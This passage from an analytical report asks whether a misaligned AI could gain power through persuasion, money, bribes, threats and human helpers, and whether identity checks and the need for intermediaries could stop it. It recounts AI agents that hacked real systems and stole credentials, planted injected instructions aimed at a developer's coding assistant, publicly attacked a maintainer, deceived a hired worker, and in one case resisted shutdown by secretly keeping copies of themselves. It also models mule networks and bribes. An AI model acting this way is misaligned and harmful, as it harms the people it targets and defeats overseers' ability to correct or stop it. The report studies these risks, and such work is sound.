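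The agent had no leverage over the maintainer and offered no reward, but it didn't rely on persuasion alone. According to SC Media, it also sent developers malicious downloads to try to get the login details it needed to approve the change itself, and hid instructions meant to manipulate one developer's AI coding assistant. These attempts failed too. Unlike participants in most persuasion experiments, the people it argued with in public had not agreed to take part. It wrote plausible replies and invented a supporter, but the maintainer sided with one attentive stranger.

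### One gain leading to another

In a separate test, Mythos 5 got much further without persuading anybody. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that a setup error left connected to the internet. Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious program on PyPI, a public library of software written in the Python programming language. It needed an email address to open an account, and a phone number to get the email address.

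Anthropic (2026) explains in a later analysis that the agent tried to pay for a phone number by using login details for online payment services and by looking for cryptocurrency. Both attempts failed, so it found a free email service that let it open the account. Fifteen real systems then installed the program, including one belonging to a security company. The program sent the company's login details to the agent, which used them to get into a database.

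This is a real example of an AI using one gain to make the next. It used the account to distribute the program, the program to collect login details, and the login details to get into the database. But it made all these gains through hacking and deceptive software, and it failed to get money when it needed some. The case supports Bengio and colleagues' suggestion that an AI could gain leverage through hacking, but gives little support to the claim that it could do so through persuasion alone.

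In July, Anthropic thought the agent had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. By September, after more analysis, the company had concluded that the agent had interpreted the evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on. Making it clearer that the environment was real had little effect on the agent's behaviour, and the agent stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

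In simulations of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after correctly writing that they were in a simulation.

Anthropic found no sign that the agent had any goal beyond completing the exercise. The AI in the escalation sequence has to keep pursuing influence for months, so this agent is an imperfect example of it. An agent whose only goal is to finish a task has no reason to keep the login details for later.

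However, agents can also leave messages and accounts for other agents to use. In the AISI tests, one agent posted public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for using accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. Similarly, Scientific American reports that OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, exchanged login details and hacking methods over several weeks. When the company deleted the message board they were using, they created another.

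An AI that its developer may soon replace would also benefit from passing accounts and information to its successor, if the successor continued the work. The agents in these cases had an obvious reason to cooperate because they had the same kind of task. A newer model with different goals might ignore or report what it inherited.

### Pressure and extortion outside tests

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. After a human maintainer rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision, according to Lynch and colleagues. The agent was running on OpenClaw, software that can give an AI agent broad permissions to act on its own.

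This happened outside a laboratory, but it isn't a clear case of blackmail. The agent published the attack instead of threatening to publish it unless the maintainer gave in. The maintainer could still have expected worse to follow, and that expectation would have worked like a threat. There is no sign that the pressure succeeded.

The attack might matter more for its effect on other maintainers. Unlike in most blackmail, the refusal and the punishment were both public, so the attack could give such agents a reputation for retaliating. If agents did this often, some volunteers might accept poor code to avoid being attacked, while others might refuse all contributions from AI. People set up such agents and write their standing instructions, so we can't tell from one incident how much of the hostility came from the model itself.

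Lynch and colleagues built a simulation inspired by the case. In it, a person told a Gemini agent to shut down its project. The agent copied its memory files to a public website and asked readers to make their own copies. It was asking strangers to help it survive, though the simulation included no strangers who could respond. When the person told it to remove the files, the agent took down the public request but secretly kept another copy.

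People have used AI for actual extortion. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Claude helped break into the organisations, choose what to steal, decide how much to demand and write the ransom notes.

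This was human misuse, because a person directed the operation for money. It is still relevant to what an AI could do, because the model did much of the skilled work in the coercive steps. It also shows again that hacking can replace several earlier steps.

### How far AI agents have got

The table covers what AI agents did themselves, including in experiments where researchers asked them to persuade people or earn money. It leaves out the human criminal's extortion.

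| Step | Furthest evidence | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Succeeded in the world, on a small scale | Models won petition signatures and small donations when researchers asked them to, but Mythos 5 failed to get its malicious code accepted |
| Money | Succeeded in the world through small open sales; unauthorised attempts failed | Agents sold a few products at a loss, one billed strangers for work they hadn't ordered, and Mythos 5 couldn't pay for a phone number |
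| Bribes | Seen in simulation | Agents bribed one another, but no known agent has bribed a person |
| Access | Succeeded in the world | Mythos 5 got into a security company's database by hacking |
| Compromising information | Seen in simulation | Models found an executive's affair in email they already had permission to read |
| Credible threats | Seen in simulation | Models threatened a fictional executive; outside tests, an agent published an attack on a maintainer |
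| Using a gain from persuasion to pay for a bribe or make a threat | Not seen | No known case |

At least one AI system has built on an earlier gain, but it did so by using stolen login details to get into another system. There is no public case of an AI persuading someone to give it money or help and then using that to bribe or threaten someone else.

Such a case could have escaped notice. After its first search missed one of the break-ins, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records from its testing and training and found no other incidents as serious as the four it had already identified. But it was searching for agents that had reached the internet during tests. The records also would not have included an agent that had spent months befriending a company's customer.

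## Can identity checks on money stop the sequence?

Mythos 5 got into a security company's database but couldn't pay for a phone number. An AI that had persuaded people to give it money would still need somewhere to keep the money and a way to pay others. *Know-your-customer (KYC) rules* legally require banks and other financial firms to establish who their customers are. If these rules worked perfectly, the housing company's agent could still persuade the retired tenant to hand over some savings, but it would have nowhere to keep them.

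### What the rules require

National know-your-customer (KYC) laws mostly follow standards from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering. According to FATF's 2025 paper *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, firms must identify their customers from reliable, independent documents or data. If the customer is a company, the firm also looks for the *beneficial owner*, the person who really owns or controls it. The firm then watches for payments that don't fit what it knows about the customer, reports suspicious ones to the authorities, and freezes money when the law requires it.

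FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, has proposed identity checks for customers of companies that issue stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to keep a steady value, usually one US dollar. Its *Proposed Rule to Implement GENIUS Act Customer Identification Program Requirements* (2026) would require issuers to collect each customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening an account. Issuers would also need procedures for customers whose identity they can't verify, including when to refuse or close an account and when to report the customer.

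An AI has no date of birth and is not a legal person, so it can't honestly pass such a check. But the check only identifies the customer, and someone or something else may decide how the customer spends money. The housing company is a real company with real directors. When its agent pays a supplier, the bank sees a verified customer paying a bill. If the agent persuades the tenant to send money straight to the clerk, the bank sees one verified customer paying another. The bank may question an unusual payment, but it has no reason to suspect that an AI is behind it.

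KYC is therefore weakest against an AI that people already trust with their accounts. Such trust is becoming more common. Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, list several payment companies that now let AI agents buy things on a customer's behalf. A spending limit or a second person's approval probably protects these customers better than another identity check.

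### Where money meets a check

Cryptocurrency lets an AI hold money without a bank. Marino and Juels explain that anyone with a pair of cryptographic keys can have an address on a *blockchain*, a shared public record of payments. The public key produces the address, which works like an account number, and the private key authorises payments from it. Nobody has to approve the address or learn who controls it. Regulators call a wallet *unhosted* if no company holds the private key for the user.

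Most KYC duties fall on the firms in the middle, so they don't apply when two people pay each other from unhosted wallets.

| What happens to the money | Does a firm check identity? |
|---|---|
| Somebody opens a bank account | Yes |
| Somebody exchanges cryptocurrency for pounds at a regulated exchange | Yes |
| Somebody buys stablecoins directly from a regulated issuer | Usually |
| An AI or a person keeps cryptocurrency in an unhosted wallet | No |
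| One unhosted wallet pays another | No, though the payment normally appears on the blockchain |

FATF (2026) calls the last case a structural gap, because no firm has a duty to report a suspicious payment. Of 66 jurisdictions that rated the risk of such payments, 58 rated it high. Only 31 of 133 said they collected data on the size of this market.

The agent could therefore pay the clerk without passing any identity check. But to put the money towards a mortgage in pounds, the clerk would normally have to use an exchange, which would know the clerk's name and could see which wallet had sent the payment. If this raised the clerk's chance of detection from 2% to 10%, the smallest acceptable bribe in the earlier example would rise from about £3,600 to £17,200. Identity checks on the clerk could thus make the bribe too expensive for the agent.

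This protection weakens if people can spend cryptocurrency without converting it. FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) says stablecoins in circulation were worth $316 billion in October 2025. It describes North Korean organisations using stablecoins to trade military equipment and raw materials directly, but says there is little data on how often people use them for ordinary purchases. A clerk who could pay for groceries and holidays in stablecoins would need an exchange less, although a mortgage lender might still ask where the money came from.

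Marino and Juels also discuss *smart contracts*, programs on a blockchain that pay out automatically when a condition is met. They argue that an AI could use these to attract criminal helpers, including politicians willing to take bribes, because the helpers wouldn't need to trust the AI. A councillor bribed by a stranger, for example, could see that the money was already set aside and that the briber couldn't refuse to pay.

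However, a smart contract can only pay for something it can verify. It could probably check a recorded council vote, but checking whether a planning file was genuine or complete would be difficult. The money also has to be in the contract in advance, and an AI with £3,000 couldn't set aside the £33,000 needed to back the promises to the five councillors. If the contract's terms were public, journalists and the police could read them too.

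### What has stopped AI agents

In 2024, somebody gave an AI agent called Terminal of Truths a wallet containing a new cryptocurrency token, GOAT. The agent promoted the token, and according to Marino and Juels, its holdings rose in value to more than $1 million. That is far more than the few thousand pounds an AI starting with only words seemed likely to raise.

The case shows that persuasion can create a lot of paper wealth in a market where few people ask who the seller is. It is weaker evidence that an AI could do this again at will. Somebody had given the agent its tokens, the price depended on temporary enthusiasm for such coins, and selling a large holding tends to push the price down. We also hear much less about agents whose tokens nobody bought.

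A poorer agent had a harder time. Schneier (2026), in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, published an email from an agent that said it had started with $4.75 in cryptocurrency and had 24 hours to reach $10. The agent reported that identity verification had blocked it "zero times in twenty hours", because other obstacles had always stopped it first:

- Several websites used captchas, the puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors.
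- Others distrusted its network address or restricted new accounts.
- Payment and freelance platforms took about two days to pay out, which was longer than the agent had.
- At least one sign-up page needed more computer memory than it could spare.

The agent did find a marketplace for AI agents that required no identification. But the only task there that it could finish in time needed a stake of $13.27, more than the agent had, to compete for $10.50.

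This is one agent's own account of one day, and AI agents sometimes misreport what they have done. The set-up also made identity checks unlikely to matter. The agent's instructions barred it from forging documents, bypassing identity checks or using its operator's identity. An agent that runs for only one day can't wait out a two-day payout delay. An agent with a month could, but it might then find that the platform requires a passport. The email is better evidence that small obstacles stop an agent with little money and time than that identity checks are useless.

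*RepliBench*, a 2025 set of tests from the AI Security Institute (AISI), examined whether AI systems could copy themselves and survive online. In one test, seven models had to fool a simple simulated identity check with a fabricated identity document and a matching selfie. All of them failed completely, though they had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. AISI concluded that an AI would probably need human help to use the traditional financial system.

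That conclusion was already uncertain when AISI published it, because better image generators had come out since the test and AISI expected newer models to do much better. Several generations of models have appeared since then, so the old failures are weak evidence of what a current model could do. The simulated check was also simple, so a model that could pass it might still fail a bank's.

Criminals already use AI to get past banks' customer checks. FATF's 2025 paper describes one jurisdiction where they opened bank accounts using synthetic identities and deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated images or recordings of people. The paper gives individual cases instead of counts, so it doesn't show how often this works. Banks have responded with stricter tests that a live person is in front of the camera, and with AI that looks for forgeries.

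In another of the paper's cases, a bank became suspicious of a company's payments and asked for photographs of its premises. The bank's software found that their background closely resembled a forged document from an earlier customer. If an AI invents many customers and its forgeries share a telltale feature, a bank that notices one forgery may be able to find the rest.

### Tracing and freezing the money

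Identity checks also help investigators after a payment. The clerk's sale of cryptocurrency would leave a record at the exchange, and the transfer between wallets would usually stay on the blockchain permanently. Investigators who later learned who controlled one wallet could follow its transfers to and from other wallets. FATF's stablecoin report describes a payment firm in Singapore that traced $5.9 million in one of its wallets to a sender that had also received money from a wallet linked to terrorist financing.

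Many stablecoin issuers can go further and freeze coins in anybody's wallet. Marino and Juels write that nobody can freeze blockchain accounts or reverse payments, but they acknowledge this exception for the main stablecoins. An AI that kept its money in one of these coins could lose all of it as soon as somebody connected the wallet with a crime.

Investigators can often see stolen money but can't recover it. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.46 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, and moved it through more than 125,000 wallets. By June, the authorities had recovered only about $55 million, or 3.8%, according to Comsure's *FATF urges more decisive global action to address Illicit Finance Risks* (2025). That recovery rate isn't typical, because the theft was unusually large and the hackers were skilled and worked for a state. But recovery is rare in general,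 and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized or froze less than 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system.

Criminals also adapt when their funds are frozen. FATF's 2026 update describes a Cambodian financial group that had laundered at least $4 billion. After a stablecoin issuer froze more than $29 million in a wallet linked to the group, the group launched its own dollar-linked stablecoin and marketed it as impossible to freeze.

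Low recovery rates matter less for a bribe than for a theft, because the town hall needs to find out who paid the clerk and doesn't need the £3,600 back. A payment record that lasts for years could make the clerk more reluctant to accept, since the bribe might be discovered long after the agent had stopped writing. But the record could also give the agent more power over a clerk who did accept, because it would be better evidence of the bribe than an anonymous sender's word.

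### The rules in late 2026

FATF wants cryptocurrency firms to follow the *Travel Rule*, which requires them to pass on information about the sender and the recipient with each payment. By 2026, 91 of the 109 jurisdictions that answered its survey had passed laws requiring this, but 55 of those 91 had not yet taken any supervisory or enforcement action under them. The rule also works only if a regulated firm is on at least one side of the payment.

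Its stablecoin report recommends that governments consider requiring issuers to be able to freeze coins in anyone's wallet, and to check identity when someone exchanges coins for ordinary money. On AI, the July 2026 update warns that criminals can run freely available models on their own computers and so avoid the safeguards of commercial ones. It calls for supervisors to take account of how well firms can detect deepfakes and synthetic identities. These standards and recommendations become binding only when governments turn them into law.

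The GENIUS Act, a new US law on stablecoins, takes effect on 18 January 2027, but its rules on money laundering are unfinished. *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) reports that a banking regulator's rule on matters such as reserves and redemption takes effect the same day, while the rules on money laundering and sanctions will come separately.

Those separate rules would give issuers considerable power over their coins but a limited duty to monitor them. FinCEN's *Proposed Rule to Implement the GENIUS Act’s Anti-Money Laundering Obligations* (2026) would require issuers to be able to freeze coins even after they have passed to people who aren't customers, but not to report suspicious payments between those people. Issuers would have to keep records of transfers of $3,000 or more, far above the roughly $100 that a recruiter paid Vlad for setting fire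 to a van.

Identity checks would have a similar limit. The agencies proposed that issuers check only the customers they deal with directly, and provisionally rejected checking everyone who holds a coin because they considered it unfeasible (Sanneh, 2026, *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*). The law firm Troutman (2026) expects a final rule in 2027 and says issuers would then have a year to comply, so the checks may not be compulsory until 2028. A further Treasury proposal would extend liability under the Act to exchanges (Sanneh, 2026, *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net*).

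The European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation applies from 10 July 2027. It prohibits cryptocurrency firms from offering anonymous accounts or handling coins designed to hide who paid whom. It also bans cash payments above €10,000 in business. It doesn't ban unhosted wallets, so an AI could still keep money in one, but converting that money at a European firm would become harder.

All these rules try to identify the person or company behind an account, but another idea is to identify the AI agent itself. Marino and Juels mention a proposed registry on the Ethereum blockchain that would record agents' identities so that strangers could decide whether to deal with them. They also suggest that exchanges look for payment patterns typical of AI agents, and that stablecoin issuers ask for evidence of human approval, such as a fingerprint, before allowing an unusual payment.

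The ten-dollar agent pointed out one reason for such a registry. It said it had declared itself an AI in everything it posted, but websites treated it just like a program that hid what it was. As long as that is true, an agent that wants to use those websites gains nothing by disclosing that it is an AI.

A registry would let honest agents identify themselves, but a misaligned agent could stay off it. The registry would stop that agent only if enough sellers and exchanges refused to deal with unregistered agents and could tell them from people. The housing company would presumably register its agent in good faith, since it doesn't know about the agent's hidden goal. Registration wouldn't prevent the bribe, but investigators who traced the clerk's payment to a registered agent would know which company to call. That raises *c*, the chance that one exposure ends everything.

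### Using somebody else's name

Criminals used real people to get past identity checks long before deepfakes existed. A *money mule* lets others move money through their account, sometimes without realising it comes from crime. A *nominee owner* is the official owner of a company that somebody else controls. A mule's documents are genuine, so the bank may find nothing wrong until it looks at the payments. Rules on beneficial owners are meant to expose nominees, but a nominee who lies convincingly can be hard to catch.

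Know-your-customer (KYC) checks mean the AI has to find a person with an account instead of opening one itself. Such people aren't especially scarce. In 2023, Europol announced that an international police operation had identified more than 10,000 money mules and led to about 1,000 arrests. But each mule can keep the money, ask for a bigger share or talk to the police, and a bank that closes the account has the mule's real name and address.

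FATF's 2025 paper describes a scenario in which AI agents recruit and manage hundreds of money mules, and move millions of dollars a month through the mules' accounts and online gambling sites. It says that several of its scenarios draw on real cases, but not whether this one does. An AI could plausibly do the administrative work, since it can write to hundreds of people at once and track every payment, but it would still need hundreds of people to act as mules.

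A simple model, with invented numbers like those in the earlier models, gives a rough estimate of how much this limits an AI. Suppose each mule's account can move £2,000 a month and has a 20% chance per month of being frozen. On average, the AI then loses one account for every £10,000 it moves. Suppose also that one freeze in twenty leads investigators to the whole network.

| Total the AI moves | Accounts frozen on the way | Chance that no freeze brings down the network |
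|---|---|---|
| £3,600 | 0.4 | 98% |
| £10,000 | 1 | 95% |
| £100,000 | 10 | 61% |
| £1 million | 100 | 0.7% |

The AI could almost certainly get enough money past the checks for a single bribe, but almost certainly not enough to bribe a whole city government. The checks also slow the AI down. With five mules at a time, it could move £10,000 a month, so moving £1 million would take more than eight years. Recruiting fifty mules would cut the time to ten months but would not reduce the number of frozen accounts, because that depends on the total amount moved.

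The result depends heavily on how often freezing one account exposes the rest of the network. If banks close accounts one at a time and nobody compares them, this might happen in one freeze in 200 instead of one in 20. The AI would then have a 61% chance of moving the full £1 million. Sharing information between banks might therefore achieve more than making each bank's identity check stricter.

Romance-baiting gangs launder billions of dollars, so organised criminals can get well past any such cap. But they rely on businesses like the Cambodian group, which had staff, bank connections and customers of its own. To move money on that scale, an AI would have to win over the people who run such a business, and they would have little reason to work for a client with only a few thousand pounds.

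## Does the need for human intermediaries stop it?

Identity checks push an AI towards people who already have bank accounts, and it would need people for other things too. Because an AI isn't a legal person, the housing company's agent can't rent a storage unit or become a company director in its own name. It would also need someone to appear in person when a notary requires it, and someone who might carry out a threat of violence.

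Almost any adult could do most of these jobs. But only someone with permission to open a confidential planning file can copy it, and only a councillor can vote on the council. For these two jobs the agent needs people with specific authority, so it has far fewer to choose from.

An AI may not need many intermediaries, though. In the original story, only the tenant and the clerk help the agent, and it can email the councillor itself. But taking over a ministry or an army would require hundreds or thousands of people, any of whom might refuse, do the job badly or tell others.

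### Four kinds of helper

An intermediary is *witting* if they know whom they serve and *unwitting* if they don't. Knowing whom they serve is different from knowing that the work is illegal. For example, a clerk who knows that selling files is a crime may still think the buyer is a property developer.

| Helper | Cost | Skill | Loyalty | What they could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwitting worker | Ordinary wages | As high as the employer can pay for | Good while the job seems honest | An invented employer, the tasks and the payments |
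| Paid accomplice | A fee that rises with the risk | Very mixed | Lasts until the risk outweighs the money | The crime and the payments, but perhaps not who ordered it |
| Believer | Often nothing | Sometimes very high, with valuable access | Strong, but to the cause | Possibly the purpose of the whole operation |
| Coerced helper | Little money, but constant attention | Limited to people the AI has a hold over | Weak | The threats and whatever the AI made them do |

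People can move from one row to another. The clerk starts as a paid accomplice by selling the first file, then becomes a coerced helper when the agent demands a second one without paying.

### What motivated American spies

Spies are among the best-documented accomplices and believers. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the US Defense Department's personnel security research centre, covers 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences, including leaks and illegal exports. The table shows their main motives, grouped by when they began.

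| Main motive | 1947–79 | 1980–89 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Loyalty to another country or cause | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Resentment, usually about work | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Pleasing someone, such as a lover or handler | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Coercion | 7% | 0% | 0% |

Coercion was the main motive for only five of the 209 people and played some part for eleven. Herbig says it faded because communist governments could no longer threaten people's relatives in Eastern Europe after the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, and because threatening to reveal that someone was gay became less effective as Americans grew more accepting. The recruiters who made these threats already had a state's control over the relatives or a widespread prejudice to exploit, and an AI that starts with only words would have neither.

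Intelligence services had the skill and money to blackmail people, so they probably found other methods more dependable. But the figures don't measure how often attempted coercion works, because researchers judged motives from public records, which leave out people who gave in and were never caught, and people who reported the threat immediately. The records may also miss cases in which a handler used a spy's earlier crimes to stop them from quitting. So the study is fairly good evidence against coercion as a way to recruit strangers, but weaker evidence against threatening to expose a clerk who has already taken a bribe.

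Most of the spies since 1990 (59%) volunteered, often by contacting an embassy. Family or friends brought in about four in ten of the rest. Both routes would be hard for a hidden AI to use, because people can't volunteer for something they don't know exists, and the AI has no family or friends to recruit. It could pose as a foreign government or a campaign group and wait for volunteers, but it would then be competing with real governments and groups for them.

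Spies can cost little. Of those who began spying after 1990 and whose payments are known, 68% received no payment. Across all three periods, about half of the unpaid spies had been intercepted before they could deliver anything, and another quarter acted out of conviction.

Some spies also became attached to their handlers. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, wrote to his handlers in 2000 that he hated their silence and complained that they might be giving up on him. An AI could answer such letters within seconds and reassure the writer as often as needed, so it might be good at this part of the work. It might also be good at hiding who the buyer is. James Fondren, a retired US Air Force officer, wrote papers for $800 to $1,500 each after a friend described the buyer as an academic contact in Hong Kong. The buyer worked for the Chinese government, and prosecutors later said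 the papers repackaged classified reports.

How long people spied is the closest measure of how long it took to discover them. Of those who began after 1990, 28% never passed on any information, 21% spied for less than a year, about a third for one to five years, and 18% for longer. If every spying career ended because of discovery, roughly 2–3% of the people who passed on information were exposed each month, compared with the 10% assumed in the growth models. At 2.5% a month, the chance of reaching 100 intermediaries in the collapse model would rise from 29% to about 77%.

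The real rate while they were spying was probably lower still, because the study includes only people who were found out, some of them long after they had stopped. Ben-Ami Kadish, for example, gave US Army documents to an Israeli handler until 1985, but the FBI didn't arrest him until 2008. The 28% who failed at the outset matter more for an AI, though, because it would have to keep approaching strangers. These spies also had trained handlers backed by a government.

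### The people who hosted the laptops

North Korea has thousands of IT workers who use false or stolen identities to get remote jobs at American companies. According to Fortune (2025), the United Nations estimates that they bring in up to $600 million a year. An employer typically sends a laptop to what it thinks is the worker's home. An American host receives it instead, keeps it running and installs software that lets the worker log in from abroad. Investigators call a house full of these machines a laptop farm.

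An AI with a remote job could do the work itself, but somebody would have to supply a name and an address. American courts have sentenced several people who did much the same for North Korea.

| Person | Firms affected | Money raised | Prison sentence | What they knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman | 309 in the US | $17 million | 8½ years | Carried on after realising it was wrong, but denied knowing about North Korea |
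| Kejia Wang | More than 100 | More than $5 million | 9 years | Knew that one contact was North Korean |
| Zhenxing Wang | Same scheme | Same scheme | 7 years 8 months | Hosted laptops and set up companies with no real business |
| Erick Prince | More than 64 | About $943,000 | 18 months | Knew that the workers were abroad and using false identities |
| Matthew Knoot | At least 4 | More than $250,000 | 18 months | Logged in to laptops meant for someone else and later misled investigators |

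Michigan Public (2025) reports that Chapman's case began in 2020, when a stranger contacted her on LinkedIn and asked her to "be the U.S. face" of their company. Her lawyers said she didn't understand at first how serious or illegal the work was. When she did, she continued in order to help pay for her mother's cancer treatment. Fortune reports that she told the FBI she had no idea North Korea was involved.

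According to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), the woman forged payroll cheques in the names of people whose identities had been stolen, and sent 49 laptops and other devices abroad. If she didn't know who she was working for, she was an unwitting intermediary in that respect, though she knew she was committing fraud. An AI in her employers' position wouldn't have had to convince her that the work was honest, or tell her who it was.

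The hosts took only a small share of the money. Knoot received $15,100, about 6% of the wages earned through the laptops he hosted, and Prince received $89,000, about 9%, according to the figures in the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*. The Wangs and four other hosts shared nearly $700,000, about 14%.

The Wangs' scheme also provided access to restricted files. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* says that in early 2024 someone abroad used one of the laptops to open such files at a defence contractor in California. Nobody had to bribe an employee, because the contractor had unknowingly supplied the scheme with the laptop. A remote job could replace two steps of the escalation sequence, earning money and buying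 access, as long as the AI could find someone to host the laptop.

Prince's scheme ran for about four years and the Wangs' for more than three, while Knoot's ended after 13 months when the FBI searched his home. Investigators reached the hosts much more easily than the people abroad. Eight of the Wangs' co-defendants were still at large in April 2026.

Hosts also seem easy to replace. In September 2026 federal agents raided more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*). The authorities charged 14 people over a scheme said to have taken $3 million from 70 employers (Otto, 2026, *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*), though it isn't clear how closely the charges and the raids were connected. Researchers expected the disruption to be brief (iTnews, *US raids 40 laptop farms for North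 Korean IT workers*).

Hosts probably know less than the court cases suggest. Prosecutors must prove that a defendant meant to commit fraud, so someone who believed they were storing equipment for a small company may never appear in court. The Justice Department says the schemes use both witting and unwitting helpers.

North Korea also had skilled workers and a network of specialists. One specialist, Oleksandr Didenko, sold the workers stolen American identities and got five years in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*. An AI could buy from such people too, but it would have to find them and persuade them that it wasn't working for the police.

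### Honest work for a false employer

People are easier to recruit if they think the work is honest. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned ChatGPT accounts used by a Russian influence operation in Latin America. The operators apparently controlled the Social Research Center, which claimed to study relations between India and Latin America. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that the operators used the invented name Mia Clark to hire, pay and direct researchers.

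OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the centre, many of them original research. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that OpenAI's evidence suggests the staff did not know they were working for Russians. A suspicious researcher who went to the police could have given them the name Mia Clark, some emails and payment records, but could not have told them about a Russian plan.

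The same operators also got unpaid help from schools that thought they were following an official's instructions. The operators said they had posed as education officials in Peru and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement had sided with the Nazis. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that a Peruvian news outlet described one such event, and that a member of the European Parliament responded to Polish coverage of it.

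Some of this comes from the operators' reports to their bosses, and OpenAI found that the operators sometimes took credit for things they hadn't done. But the articles and the school event did exist. It is less clear how much influence the research centre had, since honest articles about India don't obviously help Russia. The staff may have been most useful for making the centre look real.

A cheaper method is to use people's names without employing them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) linked the International Burke Institute to Russian accounts. The institute listed at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, none of whom had heard of it. Anyone who phoned one of them would have discovered the lie. Real employees cost more, but they can vouch for their employer in good faith when someone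 calls.

An AI could have played Mia Clark, because most of the job was writing to people and the researchers expected a distant manager. But someone, presumably the Russian side, still had to pay the salaries. An AI with a few thousand pounds could employ one researcher for perhaps a month or two.

### When the employer is an AI

In a safety test that OpenAI reported in 2023, GPT-4 got a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a captcha for it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight. A researcher operated the TaskRabbit account for the model, though the story became famous as an example of an AI hiring and deceiving a person. The test showed that GPT-4 could invent a convincing excuse, but not that it could find and pay a helper by itself.

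By 2026 there were marketplaces where AI agents could hire people. One of them, RentAHuman, opened in February and lets agents book people for errands, photographs or meetings. It soon had far more people looking for work than jobs to give them. A reporter for *Wired* who signed up found no paid work, even at $5 an hour, and many of the offers turned out to be publicity for AI start-ups. One early job was to pose with a sign saying that an AI had paid for it. In such cases people did physical tasks for money, but often because a company wanted to publicize that an AI had hired them.

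Andon Labs' Stockholm café is a better example of real employment. The agent, Mona, recruited baristas through ordinary job sites. They make coffee for real customers and know that their manager is an AI. So people will knowingly work for an AI, at least when a real company is behind the job. The café doesn't show that people would work for an anonymous AI, or do something illegal for one.

A marketplace for AI employers might be a bad place for a misaligned AI to look for help, because everyone there knows that the customer may be a machine and the website records every job. An AI that wanted to avoid attention could instead use a normal freelance website and pose as a small business.

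### Can the work be split up?

The need for human intermediaries may limit an AI's power because people are unreliable. They have consciences, make mistakes and may want more money later. A recruiter can offer more pay or a better story, but somebody has to agree each time. Russia's online recruiters had plenty of money and still complained that it was hard to find reliable people to commit sabotage.

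The reply is that an AI could split a job into pieces so small that nobody sees its purpose. One person might photograph a building, another look up its owner, and a third deliver an envelope, and none of them would have any reason to object. An AI could manage thousands of such tasks, a workload that would exhaust a human organiser.

Suppose one accomplice knows the whole plan and has a 10% chance of telling the police, which would end it. The AI could instead split the work among twenty people, each with a 2% chance of reporting something odd. If each report has a 5% chance of leading investigators to the AI, the total risk is about 2%. But if the payments or messages are easy to connect, and each report has a 50% chance of leading to the AI, the total risk is about 18%, which is higher than with one accomplice.

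Small tasks can also go wrong. If each of the twenty people has a 90% chance of doing their part properly, the chance that all of them succeed is only 12%. Hiring two people for every task raises this to 82% if their mistakes are independent. But it also doubles the wages and raises the risk of discovery to 4% or 33%, depending on how easily investigators can connect the reports. Somebody also has to check the work for errors, such as a photograph of the wrong building.

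Splitting a task among several people works best for ordinary labour such as research, translation or deliveries. It helps much less when the job is plainly a crime. The men who burned the London warehouse didn't know why anyone wanted it destroyed, but they knew they were starting a fire. The clerk can see that the planning file is confidential, however small a part of it the agent requests. A councillor's vote can't be split at all.

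The agent could avoid the need for a bribe by posing as the council's auditor when it asks the clerk for the file, much as the Russian operators posed as education officials. But the clerk would then have taken no money and committed no obvious crime, so the agent would get the file but nothing it could use to blackmail the clerk.

Unwitting helpers therefore seem more useful for making money and gathering information than for coercion. They are loyal because they think they are doing normal work, and involvement in a threat would end that loyalty. An AI trying to coerce a single councillor might still get the human help it needs with money and patience. The need for people is a much greater obstacle to controlling institutions, because officials and soldiers would have to obey the AI's orders day after day, and many would eventually ask where the orders came from.

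### Could machines replace them?

Machines and automated services already do some of the work that used to need a person. A company can scan a customer's post and forward it by email, and online services will register a business or rent out computers. Delivery robots and self-driving cars can move parcels. An AI that uses these services has fewer people to persuade, but it has to satisfy more companies, which keep records, can close an account and often have to check who their customers are.

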